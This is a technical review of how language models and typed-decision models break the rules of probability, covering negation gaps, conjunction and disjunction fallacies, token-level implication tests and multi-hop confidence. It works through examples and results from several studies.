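Here s(X), n(X) and d(X) are the probabilities of "yes" to the three questions about X, and c(X) is the probability of X in the multiple-choice question. If all the answers come from one distribution P, then s(X) and c(X) both equal P(X). Exactly one label applies, so "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event, and n(X) and d(X) both equal 1 − P(X). The other identities follow by substitution. For example, d(X) equals s(Y) + s(Z) because 1 − P(X) = P(Y) + P(Z).

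The answers below are invented for the screening item, but their averages for the three yes-or-no forms match those of Jev, one of the systems in the study.

| Probability given to | X = entailment | X = neutral | X = contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X", s | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| "The label is not X", n | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| "The label is Y or Z", d | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| X in the multiple-choice question, c | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

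None of these numbers looks odd alone, but together they break every identity.

| Identity | X = entailment | X = neutral | X = contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(X) + n(X) = 1 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| s(X) + d(X) = 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| d(X) = n(X) | 0.91 and 0.94 | 0.57 and 0.62 | 0.39 and 0.46 |
| d(X) = s(Y) + s(Z) | 0.91 and 1.06 | 0.57 and 0.70 | 0.39 and 0.52 |
| s(X) = c(X) | 0.08 and 0.02 | 0.44 and 0.29 | 0.62 and 0.69 |

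The remaining two checks compare different labels. The three values of s should add up to 1 but add up to 1.14. "Contradiction" implies "entailment or contradiction", so it cannot be more likely than the longer statement, but its value is 0.62 and the longer statement's is 0.57. "Neutral" (0.44) and "entailment or neutral" (0.39) break the same rule.

The identity s(X) + d(X) = 1 nearly holds in this example only because two errors cancel. The single-label answers are too high and the either-or answers are too low. A researcher who checked only that identity would conclude that the model was almost coherent.

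### The size and direction of the gap

The negation gap of a pair is s(X) + n(X) − 1. The mean absolute gap measures the size of the violations, and the mean signed gap measures their overall direction. If the probabilities in one pair add up to 1.2 and those in another add up to 0.8, the mean absolute gap is 0.2 but the mean signed gap is zero. A positive signed gap means the model gives too much probability to "yes" across the two questions, and a negative one means too little.

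Some measures count a violation only when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to more than one. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, point out that a model that never commits to either has no violations under such a measure. For example, a model that gave both a probability of 0.1 would get a perfect score.

### Jev and two readouts of Qwen

Li and colleagues used 100 items like the screening example and 60 medical research questions, which had the labels "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive". Each of the 160 items had three labels, giving 480 negation pairs. They compared Jev, a typed-decision model made by TypeSafe, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The researchers read Qwen's probabilities both from the first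 token of a yes-or-no reply and from numbers it wrote for "yes" and "no".

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean signed gap | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Suppose software treats a probability above 0.5 as "yes" and one below it as "no". Using Qwen's first-token probabilities, it would have rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Using the probabilities that Qwen wrote out as numbers, it would more often have accepted both. Because the direction of the error reverses with the method of reading out the probability, Qwen's beliefs alone can't explain it.

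Qwen's stated probabilities break the rule less often than Jev's, but by a larger amount when they do. Rounding probably accounts for this. Of the 960 probabilities Qwen stated, 70 percent were either 0.95 or 0.05. A pair with one of each adds up to exactly 1, while a pair with 0.95 twice adds up to 1.9.

### Confidence, double negatives and noise

Jev's smaller gap could reflect greater confidence rather than greater coherence, because a system that answers close to 0 or 1 will have a small gap as long as it gets the direction right. To test this, Li and colleagues compared the two systems on the 253 pairs where their first-token probabilities for "the label is X" were within 0.1 of each other. Jev's mean gap on these pairs was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so the difference was as large as before.

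Two of the labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already express falsity, so "not contradiction" is a kind of double negative. Removing these two labels raised Qwen's gap to 0.385, because Qwen had done best on them, so double negatives don't appear to have caused its gap. Jev's gap was 0.057 without the two labels.

Random variation between runs also inflates the absolute gap, even when answers are coherent on average. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give the example of a model that answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance to both a statement and its negation. Both answers average 0.5, so the averages add up to one, but individual pairs of answers have a mean absolute gap of 0.3. Li and colleagues measured this variation by asking Jev every question twice. Jev's gap was 0.064, while a coherent system with the same amount of variation would have shown a gap of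 about 0.013. Averaging Jev's two answers only reduced its gap to 0.063. For Qwen's first-token readout, the corresponding noise level was 0.006.

Replies that began with other words had little effect on the first-token readout, since "yes" and "no" together usually had about 97 percent of the probability. Excluding every readout where their combined probability was below 80 percent left the difference between the systems almost unchanged.

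These checks make it unlikely that the difference between Jev and this readout is an artifact. They don't show that typed-decision models are generally more coherent than language models. The study tested only one of each, and another study found that GPT-5's probabilities satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

### Which questions cause the gap

A coherent model's answers to the three "is X" questions average 1/3, so its answers to the "is not X" and "is Y or Z" questions average 2/3. Li and colleagues compared the actual averages with these values.

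| Form of question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | Not asked |

Jev and Qwen's stated probabilities both have a signed gap of +0.054, but for different reasons. Jev gives too much probability to single labels, while its probabilities for negated statements are almost correct on average. Qwen's stated probabilities are nearly right for single labels but too high for negated statements.

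With the first-token readout, Qwen gives too little probability to all three forms. The shortfall is greatest for "the label is Y or Z", which doesn't contain the word "not", so a failure to process that word cannot be the whole explanation. The worst label is entailment, where Qwen gives an average of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment", for a total of 0.53 instead of 1.

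Jev's gap was larger when it was unsure than when it was confident. Its mean gap was 0.142 when the probability it gave to "the label is X" was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when that probability was at least 0.4 from 0.5. Qwen's first-token gap stayed between 0.27 and 0.33 at every level of confidence.

A model that ignores negation altogether shows a third pattern. According to *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), some open models built in Jev's style return almost the same probability with or without "Is it false that" before the question. If both answers are p, they add up to 2p, whereas coherent answers would add up to 1. The gap is zero at p = 0.5 and grows as p moves toward 0 or 1. At p = 0.9, for example, the sum is 1.8.

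A general preference for the word "no" would help explain the sums below one. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that models leaned toward "no" on plain questions in every combination of model and language it tested. On negative questions, the lean reversed in 19 of 48 combinations, so a single correction for word preference would not work everywhere. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no".

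*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated several possible causes of yes-no bias. Huang asked ten recent models whether they approved or opposed a course of action in moral dilemmas, swapped the order of "yes" and "no", and repeated the questions with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values indicate a lean toward "no", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. The answer word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position in the prompt for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had almost no preference for rejecting or endorsing an action.

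OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, run without reasoning, showed the opposite pattern. Its lean on ordinary yes-or-no questions was only −0.08, but its preference for the affirmative verdict was +0.42 with neutral labels. A model with a small negation gap can therefore still be biased in another format. Li and colleagues always told Qwen to answer "yes or no", in that order, so their results cannot separate a preference for the word from a preference for its position.

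### Three yes-or-no answers in place of one choice

A programmer who wants probabilities for several options can ask one multiple-choice question or a separate question about each option. For the three labels, Jev's separate answers added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's first-token answers added up to 0.71 on average, and to less than one on 132 items. Jev's total exceeds one by more than its negation gap because the same small excess on "the label is X" is added three times.

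Dividing each yes-or-no probability by their total makes them sum to 1. In the screening example, this changes 0.08, 0.44 and 0.62 to 0.07, 0.39 and 0.54. The multiple-choice probabilities were 0.02, 0.29 and 0.69, and the average difference from them grows slightly, from 0.093 to 0.097. Rescaling can't remove the difference because it preserves the ratios between options, and the two methods give different ratios. Contradiction is 1.4 times as likely as neutral in the yes-or-no answers, and 2.4 times as likely in the multiple-choice answer.

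Li and colleagues found the same thing in the real data. Rescaling reduced the difference between the two formats by about a third for Qwen's first-token readout, from 0.131 to 0.085 per label. It did not reduce the difference for Jev, which went from 0.091 to 0.096.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, obtained similar results with three models called JevK5, which have 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The total variation distance between rescaled yes-or-no answers about four news topics and the multiple-choice answer was 0.44, 0.24 and 0.22, from the smallest model to the largest. The negation gap, measured on questions about whether a response contained made-up content, also fell with model size, from 0.186 to 0.136 and 0.089. The size of the gap could be used to flag wrong decisions, with an AUROC of 0.91.

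Multiple-choice probabilities aren't a neutral standard either, because they depend on which options the question lists, even though they always add up to one within a question. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) asked Jev to choose between the correct category for a customer's request and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1 percent of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds between the original two by 0.20 to 0.23. That shift is what remained after subtracting the noise from repeating the same question, which was 0.15 to 0.17.

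Merging options causes larger errors. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, studied decision models that answer questions about images. One model gave a probability of 0.98 to a guitar being to the upper left of a dog. When the researchers combined "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave it 0.31 and chose "center". Across 3,427 merged options, this model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of its parts. In a coherent distribution, a merged option is at least as likely as each of its parts, but in 31 percent of cases the model gave it at least 5 points less than its most likely part alone.

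Separate questions avoid this dependence on the list. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev one yes-or-no question per option, adding options barely changed the ratios between answers. But the option with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the option Jev picked from a list. A list lets the model compare options directly, which seems to help it choose, but it also makes each option's probability depend on which others are listed.

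The format also has to suit the question. If several options can be true together, their yes-or-no probabilities may add up to more than one. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that Jev and two other decision models put most of the probability on one correct choice even when they ranked all the correct choices above all the wrong ones. A low multiple-choice probability then doesn't mean the option is probably false.

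Open questions don't come with a list of choices, but a model can generate one. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), a model generated ten candidate answers to each question and gave its confidence in each separately. Even after an adjustment to avoid counting the same answer twice, the confidences often added up to more than one, including when the model's own answer was right. The total was higher on average when that answer was wrong.

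### Complements and more specific claims

These tests give the model definitions of the labels and a text to judge. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, instead used freestanding claims whose truth is uncertain, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o generated 517 claims, along with the complement, a more specific version and a more general version of each, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. They used 117 claims to choose a prompt and the other 400 to test seven models, though they tested GPT-4o on only 100 of those.

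They obtained probabilities in four ways. First, they asked the model for a number directly. Second, they added "Let's think step by step" to the question. For both of these methods, they averaged five replies. Third, they had the model write arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against those arguments, and rate the strength of each. They then combined the ratings with a formula. Fourth, for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they averaged the five most likely number tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The table gives averages over the seven models for the methods used with all of them.

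| Method | Claim and complement miss 1 by more than 0.10 | Specific version rated less likely | General version rated more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 58% | 72% |
| Step by step | 73% | 58% | 73% |
| Arguments for and against | 71% | 58% | 73% |

A coherent model would score 0 percent in the first column of results. The method made little difference on average, but it mattered for individual models. Writing arguments reduced the share of Llama 3's pairs that missed by more than 0.10 from 94 to 72 percent, but raised Gemma's from 66 to 84 percent. GPT-4o missed by that much on 59 percent of pairs with the direct question and 58 percent with weighted number tokens. The weighted tokens improved its ordering of claims, however. The share of cases in which it rated the specific version less likely rose from 66 to 76 percent, and the share in which it rated the general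 version more likely rose from 74 to 83 percent.

The results on specific and general claims overstate the incoherence because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures. They reasoned that each change to a claim altered its probability. That is fair for an ideal reasoner, but the two probabilities are incoherent only if the specific version's is higher. A model that rounds to the nearest 5 percent may give 70 percent for both versions without contradicting itself.

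Rounding cannot explain the errors on complements in the same way. Rounding two numbers to the nearest 5 percent changes their sum by at most 5 points, and most pairs missed 100 percent by more than 10 points. These models were much less coherent than Qwen3.8-27B, whose stated probabilities missed by more than 10 points on only 12 percent of pairs. They were also older, with none newer than August 2024, and the researchers had asked GPT-4o for claims with probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, a range that leaves more room for the sum to be off.

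### Does negation have to fail?

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that incoherence about negation follows from the way language models work. Their argument has four steps:

1. A language model spreads its probability over strings of text, and the total is one.
2. "It is raining" and "It is not raining" are two of these strings. If any other string has a probability above zero, the two together have less than one.
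3. Under the rules of probability, a claim and its negation must have exactly one between them.
4. The model's distribution therefore differs from every coherent distribution over claims, and a model whose output follows it will affirm things that no coherent reasoner could.

Logical truths create a similar problem. "It is not the case that it is both raining and not raining" should have probability 1, and so should the same sentence about snow. But a language model's probabilities over strings sum to 1, so two different sentences can't both have probability 1.

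The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that the probability of a sentence is the model's degree of belief in what the sentence means. Suppose that, after some passage, "It is raining" has a probability of 0.02 and "It is not raining" has 0.01. The missing 0.97 belongs to sentences about other things, so it reflects how likely the passage is to turn to the weather, not whether it is raining. The argument therefore gives a good reason not to test coherence with the likelihoods of whole sentences, which compete for probability much as "Bathtub" and "Whirlpool bath" did in the earlier example.

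A model computes separate distributions over replies to "Is the label X?" and "Is the label not X?", so nothing in the calculation makes the two probabilities of "yes" sum to 1. In a similar case, Asher and Bhar trained small and large versions of two older models to answer simple questions, such as whether there was a red car, given a text that mentioned one or denied there was one. The large versions answered perfectly, which Asher and Bhar suggest was because the models considered only two possible continuations.

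The measurements also don't fit the mechanism. Competition from other strings could only push a sum below one, but Jev's answers and Qwen's stated numbers add up to more than one on average. Qwen's first-token sums are below one, but Li and colleagues had already divided by the total for "yes" and "no", which removes the competition. Step 2 also guarantees only some shortfall, which could be 0.001, while Asher and Bhar's definition of a "strong hallucination" requires a significant divergence.

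They add that a model must eventually make an error in a long enough chain of valid reasoning, because the probability of the chain falls with every step. This doesn't follow if the model always takes the most likely next step. If each valid step in a chain of 100 has a probability of 0.99, the whole chain has a probability of only 0.37, but the model would still never choose an invalid step.

Asher and Bhar propose computing the probability of a negated sentence by subtracting the probability of the positive sentence from 1. If a model gives Paris, Marseille and Toulouse probabilities of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 of being the capital of France, the negated statements receive 0.2, 0.95 and 0.85. These add up to 2, as they should when exactly two of the three negated statements are true. The language model RoBERTa-large filled the blank in a sentence and in its negation with the same word in 32 of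 51 cases without this rule, and in none with it.

The rule makes the negation gap zero by definition, but any error in the positive answer carries over to the negated one. For Jev, it would change the average for "the label is not X" from 0.674 to 1 − 0.380 = 0.620, which is further from the coherent value of 0.667. The three single-label answers would still add up to 1.14.

### Negation or wording?

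The gap might have less to do with negation than with sensitivity to any change of wording. Li and colleagues raise this objection to their own study, which had no control with ordinary paraphrases. The closest substitute is their comparison of "the label is not X" with "the label is Y or Z", which mean the same thing in their questions. Jev's answers to these differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation gap of 0.064. Li and colleagues also cite an informal audit of Jev on topic classification, in which the negation gap was only 0.016 and no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Rajput and colleagues found another sign that wording affects Jev's answers. When they added a paraphrase of the wrong option to a list, the paraphrase received about a third of the two wordings' combined probability, rather than the half it would have received if Jev treated them equally.

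The negation gap for Jev may therefore be mostly a wording effect. The objection is weaker for Qwen's first-token readout, where the negation gap was 0.293 and the two wordings of the complement differed by 0.106.

Imel and Qi ran the missing control on three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The models played agents in a simulated network, where each agent states the probability of a claim after seeing its own previous estimate and those of its neighbors. Imel and Qi replaced the claim with its complement and every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p, so that a coherent agent's two answers would add up to one. They built 24 small worlds with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and wrote a paraphrase of each description. The gap between complements was two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase.

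Both outcomes were described positively in the main version of this test, so the word "not" did not cause the gaps. The models had to handle reversed numbers as well as a different claim, and Imel and Qi do not assume that the two kinds of rewording are equally hard. Still, the result makes general sensitivity to wording an unlikely explanation for the gaps in these three models. Nobody has run the same comparison on Li and colleagues' items.

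Even where wording explains the gap, the answers remain incoherent. If "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event, they must have the same probability, so a model that gives them 0.62 and 0.57 is inconsistent whatever probability it gives X. The explanation matters for the remedy, since averaging over many wordings should shrink a gap caused by accidents of phrasing but would not remove a bias that all the wordings share. Jev's separate answers added up to more than one on 159 of 160 items, which is far too regular for random variation. However, every one of those questions began with "Is it true that the label is", and another template might produce a smaller bias or one in the opposite direction.

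## Conjunctions and implications

The negation rule is an equation, so any miss breaks it. The rules for conjunctions only set limits:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The lower limit holds because P(A or B) equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) and can't exceed 1. P(A or B) must also be at least as large as the larger of P(A) and P(B), and no larger than their sum.

The upper limit on conjunctions is a case of the implication rule, also called monotonicity. How often a model breaks this rule depends on the questions as well as the model. In most places, "snow on Monday" is so much less likely than "snow this year" that a large error in either probability would not break the rule. But "snow on Monday" and "snow on Monday or Tuesday morning" may be so close in probability that an error of 0.02 breaks it.

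### The conjunction fallacy

People often break the upper limit. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants consistently rated "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This is an error, called the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can be true only if the second is too.

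Some readers may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case they have made no mistake. But the fallacy persisted in later experiments that tried to rule out such readings.

The Linda problem is so famous that a model may have already learned its answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes an altered version that can reveal this. It adds to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. A model that repeats the famous answer, "bank teller", is wrong because the description already says she is active in the movement.

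Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, asked Jev, the typed-decision model from the negation tests, whether it was more probable that a person has a certain job or that the person has that job and belongs to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the familiar, original problem but incorrectly in all 500 responses to an adapted version, where it gave the correct option a probability of less than 3 percent.

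They then wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev chose the conjunction in 54 percent of them. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. Jev was right 40 percent of the time when the conjunction came first and 52 percent when it came second. In two scenarios, reversing the order changed its accuracy from 0 to 100 percent.

Wrong answers to a question about probability, like these, are slightly different from a pair of incoherent probabilities. Jev's output was its probability that each option was the right choice, not its probability that the person had the job. Testing the conjunction rule itself requires a separate probability for each statement.

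### GPT-5 on an election task

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, collected such numbers using a task that Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues had given to Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant made 78 judgments about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win states from a set of three, such as Ohio, Missouri and Michigan. Six judgments concerned a single state. The others concerned conjunctions, disjunctions ("or" statements) and conditionals about two states, each asked in both orders.

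The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants, which produced 43,134 estimates. Each time, they told it to answer as someone of that participant's age, gender, education and home state. They reused the original instructions, which asked for intuitive whole numbers from 0 to 100. To imitate human working memory, they let the model see only the opening instructions and its seven most recent questions and answers.

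| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions rated likelier than at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these rated likelier than both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions rated less likely than at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of these rated less likely than both parts | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| "Trump wins" plus "Biden wins": mean distance from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Four possible results in two states: mean distance from 1 | 1.250 | 0.00108 |

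GPT-5 was far more coherent than the participants, but the memory limit makes it hard to compare its results on negation with those on conjunction. The model had access only to its last seven answers, and the six single-state questions came first. When it estimated Biden's chance of winning Ohio after Trump's, it therefore only had to subtract its earlier answer from 100. The single-state answers dropped out of the memory window as the model answered the questions about conjunctions and disjunctions. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the size of the window to have only minor effects, but they didn't vary it.

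The 18.8 percent also includes conjunctions that were too high by a single point. GPT-5's average answers imply that it gave Trump about a 91 percent chance of winning Missouri and a 68 percent chance of winning Ohio. A candidate strong enough to win Ohio would almost certainly have won Missouri too, so a sensible estimate for winning both is just below 68 percent. A slightly different estimate on a later question is enough to break the rule. Consistent with this, the number of fallacies depended strongly on which three states a run covered, while the personas had little effect.

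GPT-5 runs with more conjunction fallacies also had more disjunction fallacies. The correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. Imannezhad and colleagues took this as a sign that a single mechanism causes both errors in GPT-5, but added that the low error rates might also have produced the correlation. Another possible explanation is that "Trump wins Ohio or Michigan" is the negation of "Biden wins Ohio and Michigan". Suppose GPT-5 gives Biden a 32 percent chance of winning Ohio and a 35 percent chance of winning both states, which is 3 points too high. If its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100 percent, it must give Trump 68 percent for Ohio and 65 percent for "Ohio or Michigan", which is 3 points too low. Every conjunction fallacy then comes with a disjunction fallacy of the same size, which would also explain why the two rates were almost identical.

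GPT-5's training data could have included the winner of the 2020 election, so the researchers repeated the task with 100 of the personas and unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates in 2028. The error rates fell further, to 12.9 percent for conjunctions and 14.7 percent for disjunctions. Exposure to the 2020 result therefore doesn't explain why GPT-5 made fewer errors than people.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) directly tested whether seeing related statements together changes how models rate them. Jhang wrote 20 profiles in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, who hikes most weekends and records every bird species he sees. The statements about him are that he belongs to a birdwatching club (A), that he drives a long-haul truck (B), and that he does both. Each model rated the statements either in separate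 calls or in a single reply.

Jhang subtracted the probability of B, the less likely statement, from that of the conjunction. A positive difference breaks the rule, because a conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts. The average difference was higher when the models rated the statements separately, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 3.4 and 3.3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort.

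These effects are real but small, and a higher difference isn't necessarily a violation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at high effort gave the conjunction a lower probability than B on average, even in separate calls. Using a single prompt also changes two things, since it both makes the rule visible and puts all the answers in one reply. Still, a shift of two or three points could matter in a test like the election task, which counts violations of any size.

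### "Dog" and "mammal"

Base models, which only continue text, need a different kind of test. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested twelve of them on short statements such as "A Golden Retriever is a ___". If "dog" is a valid continuation, "mammal" must be too. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so the two words can't both have a probability near 1.

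Richardson and colleagues therefore convert each token probability into the probability that the word is a valid continuation:

log-odds of being valid = log-odds of the token + C

C is the entropy of the most likely next tokens, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability among them. Adding C to a word's log-odds multiplies its odds by e to the power of C, roughly the number of plausible words. For example, if there are ten plausible words and "dog" has a token probability of 0.60, its odds rise from 1.5 to 15, so its probability of being valid is 0.94. If "mammal" has a token probability of 0.04, its odds rise from 0.042 to 0.42, so its probability of being valid is 0.29.

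The researchers then compute the probability that the logical rule holds, treating the two words as independent. "If dog, then mammal" fails only when "dog" is valid and "mammal" is not:

score = 1 − P(dog valid) × (1 − P(mammal valid))

In the example, the score is 1 − 0.94 × 0.71 = 0.33. If both probabilities were 0.5, the score would be 0.75, which serves as the chance level. To compare different rules, they also compute how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieves:

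ρ = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A perfect score gives ρ = 1 and a chance score gives ρ = 0. The main results are the percentages of examples on which a model scores above chance. This is a lenient test of monotonicity, because some pairs that break the rule also pass. A pair that obeys it never scores below 0.75, but probabilities of 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "mammal", which break it, score 0.82.

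The negation rule requires a word to be valid in exactly one of two statements, such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "A Golden Retriever is not a dog". A model scores above the chance level of 0.5 only if it gives the word a probability above 0.5 of being valid in one statement and below 0.5 in the other. The twelve models did this on 16 to 23 percent of examples. In most other cases, they rated the word as likely to be valid in both statements or unlikely to be valid in either.

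These low scores reflect the way text is written more than what the models believe. "A Golden Retriever is not a dog for a small apartment" is a reasonable sentence, so a good predictor of text should give "dog" some probability after "is not a", but the test counts this as a failure to understand negation.

On implications, larger models did worse than smaller ones in all three families.

| Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
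|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million to 12 billion parameters) | 79.7% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion) | 68.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion) | 82.8% | 64.1% |

Individual examples suggest why. The numbers below are the converted probabilities that each word is valid.

| Statement | Word | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctenocephalides felis is a type of ___ | flea | 0.07 | 0.83 |
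| | insect | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Satsuma is a type of ___ | mandarin | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| | fruit | 0.76 | 0.12 |

The larger model appears to have learned that *Ctenocephalides felis* is a flea, so it gives a high probability to "flea" as the next word and leaves little for "insect". This lowers ρ from 0.94 to −2.21 on this example, even though the larger model has learned more about the animal. It would be odd to conclude that the model is 83 percent sure the animal is a flea and only 3 percent sure it is an insect.

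The conversion cannot remove this competition. Both words follow the same prompt, so it multiplies their odds by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. To obey monotonicity, a model would have to give "mammal" at least as high a probability as "dog" of being the next word, which is a poor prediction of how people write about Golden Retrievers. The fall in scores is therefore better evidence about word choice than about belief. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners.

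Results on incompatible words fit this explanation. When a statement could end in "mammal" or "reptile" but not both, competition between the words helps a model keep the probability of one of them low. On these examples, no model family showed the steep fall in scores seen on implications. Gemma's smallest model scored 48.7 percent, and its three larger models scored between 54.7 and 57.3 percent.

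The decline on implications also doesn't depend on the exact conversion. When the researchers based C on the number of likely words instead of their entropy, Gemma's score still fell, from 83.7 to 56.5 percent. Other results were less stable. On statements that put a place in two locations, the same change raised the score of the largest Gemma model from 23.8 to 59.4 percent.

Asking about each statement separately avoids the competition, because a model can give "yes" a probability near 1 for both "Is a Golden Retriever a dog?" and "Is a Golden Retriever a mammal?" Freedman and Toni tested specific and general claims this way, but they used instruction-tuned models and had them state their probabilities as numbers.

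### Questions that need two facts

Matta and colleagues tested the conditional rule and monotonicity on questions that require two steps, or "hops". An invented example is "In which country was the author of this novel born?" The first hop is to identify the author. The second is to say where that author was born, after the researcher supplies the author's name.

Their main experiments used a reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which answered each question 16 times. They measured its confidence in three ways: a stated probability, the token probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer, and the share of the 16 answers that agreed. Qwen also grouped answers with the same meaning. For the full question and the second hop, they used the highest confidence in any answer.

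The first check compares confidence in the full answer with the product of the confidences in the two hops:

deviation = |confidence in full answer − confidence in first hop × confidence in second hop|

The second check is monotonicity. Matta and colleagues reason that the full question is harder than its second hop, so the model should not be more confident in its answer to the full question. When they measured confidence by sampling frequency, the model failed this check on 31.0 percent of questions.

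The table also includes results on single-step factual questions. For these, it gives the sum of the model's confidence in its different answers to the same question, which should be 1, along with calibration error and AUROC.

| | Stated probability | Token probability of "True" | Sampling frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean deviation from the product | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Mean distance of the total from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
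| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

Stated probabilities look best in the first row, but only because nearly all of them were close to 1.0. If a model gives 1.0 to everything, the product rule holds because 1.0 = 1.0 × 1.0. Monotonicity also holds because no answer gets a higher probability than any other, and rewording a question doesn't change the probability. Matta and colleagues call this saturation, and it also explains why they found monotonicity violations on only 4.9 percent of questions with a saturated readout.

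The second row shows the problem, because the stated probabilities of rival answers to the same question added up to about 6 on average. Sampling frequencies score perfectly here for an equally trivial reason, since shares of the same 16 answers always add up to 1. A fair comparison of readouts therefore needs several rules, including one that a constant answer of 1.0 would break.

The saturated readouts had by far the largest calibration errors in Matta and colleagues' study, so the results don't support their argument that saturation lowers calibration error. Saturation would lower it only on questions that the model nearly always gets right.

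### Does the full answer imply the smaller one?

The 31.0 percent figure counts as incoherence only if a correct answer to the full question guarantees a correct answer to the second hop. Matta and colleagues say the dataset's construction guarantees this, but a model can reach the full answer by a different route.

Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability to Anna having written the novel and 10 percent to Ben, who is the real author. It correctly treats it as certain that Anna was born in Norway, and it gives equal probabilities to Ben having been born in Sweden or Denmark.

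| Question | Best answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| In which country was the author born? | Norway | 0.90 |
| Who wrote the novel? (correct answer) | Ben | 0.10 |
| Ben wrote the novel. In which country was he born? | Sweden or Denmark | 0.50 |

The model's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.50 when it is given the author's name, which the test records as a violation of monotonicity. The deviation from the product is 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.85. Yet these probabilities are coherent, because they all come from a distribution that gives 0.90 to "Anna, Norway", 0.05 to "Ben, Sweden" and 0.05 to "Ben, Denmark". The initial confidence was high because the model gave 0.90 to the wrong author, so it should fall when that error is corrected.

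A model can also be confident in the final answer without being able to answer the first hop. If it assigns nearly all its probability to five French novelists as the author, it can be confident that the answer is France even if it can't identify which of them wrote the book. This case matters because the paper's appendix describes the paired question as the first hop, while the main text describes it as the second. The implication can fail under either description.

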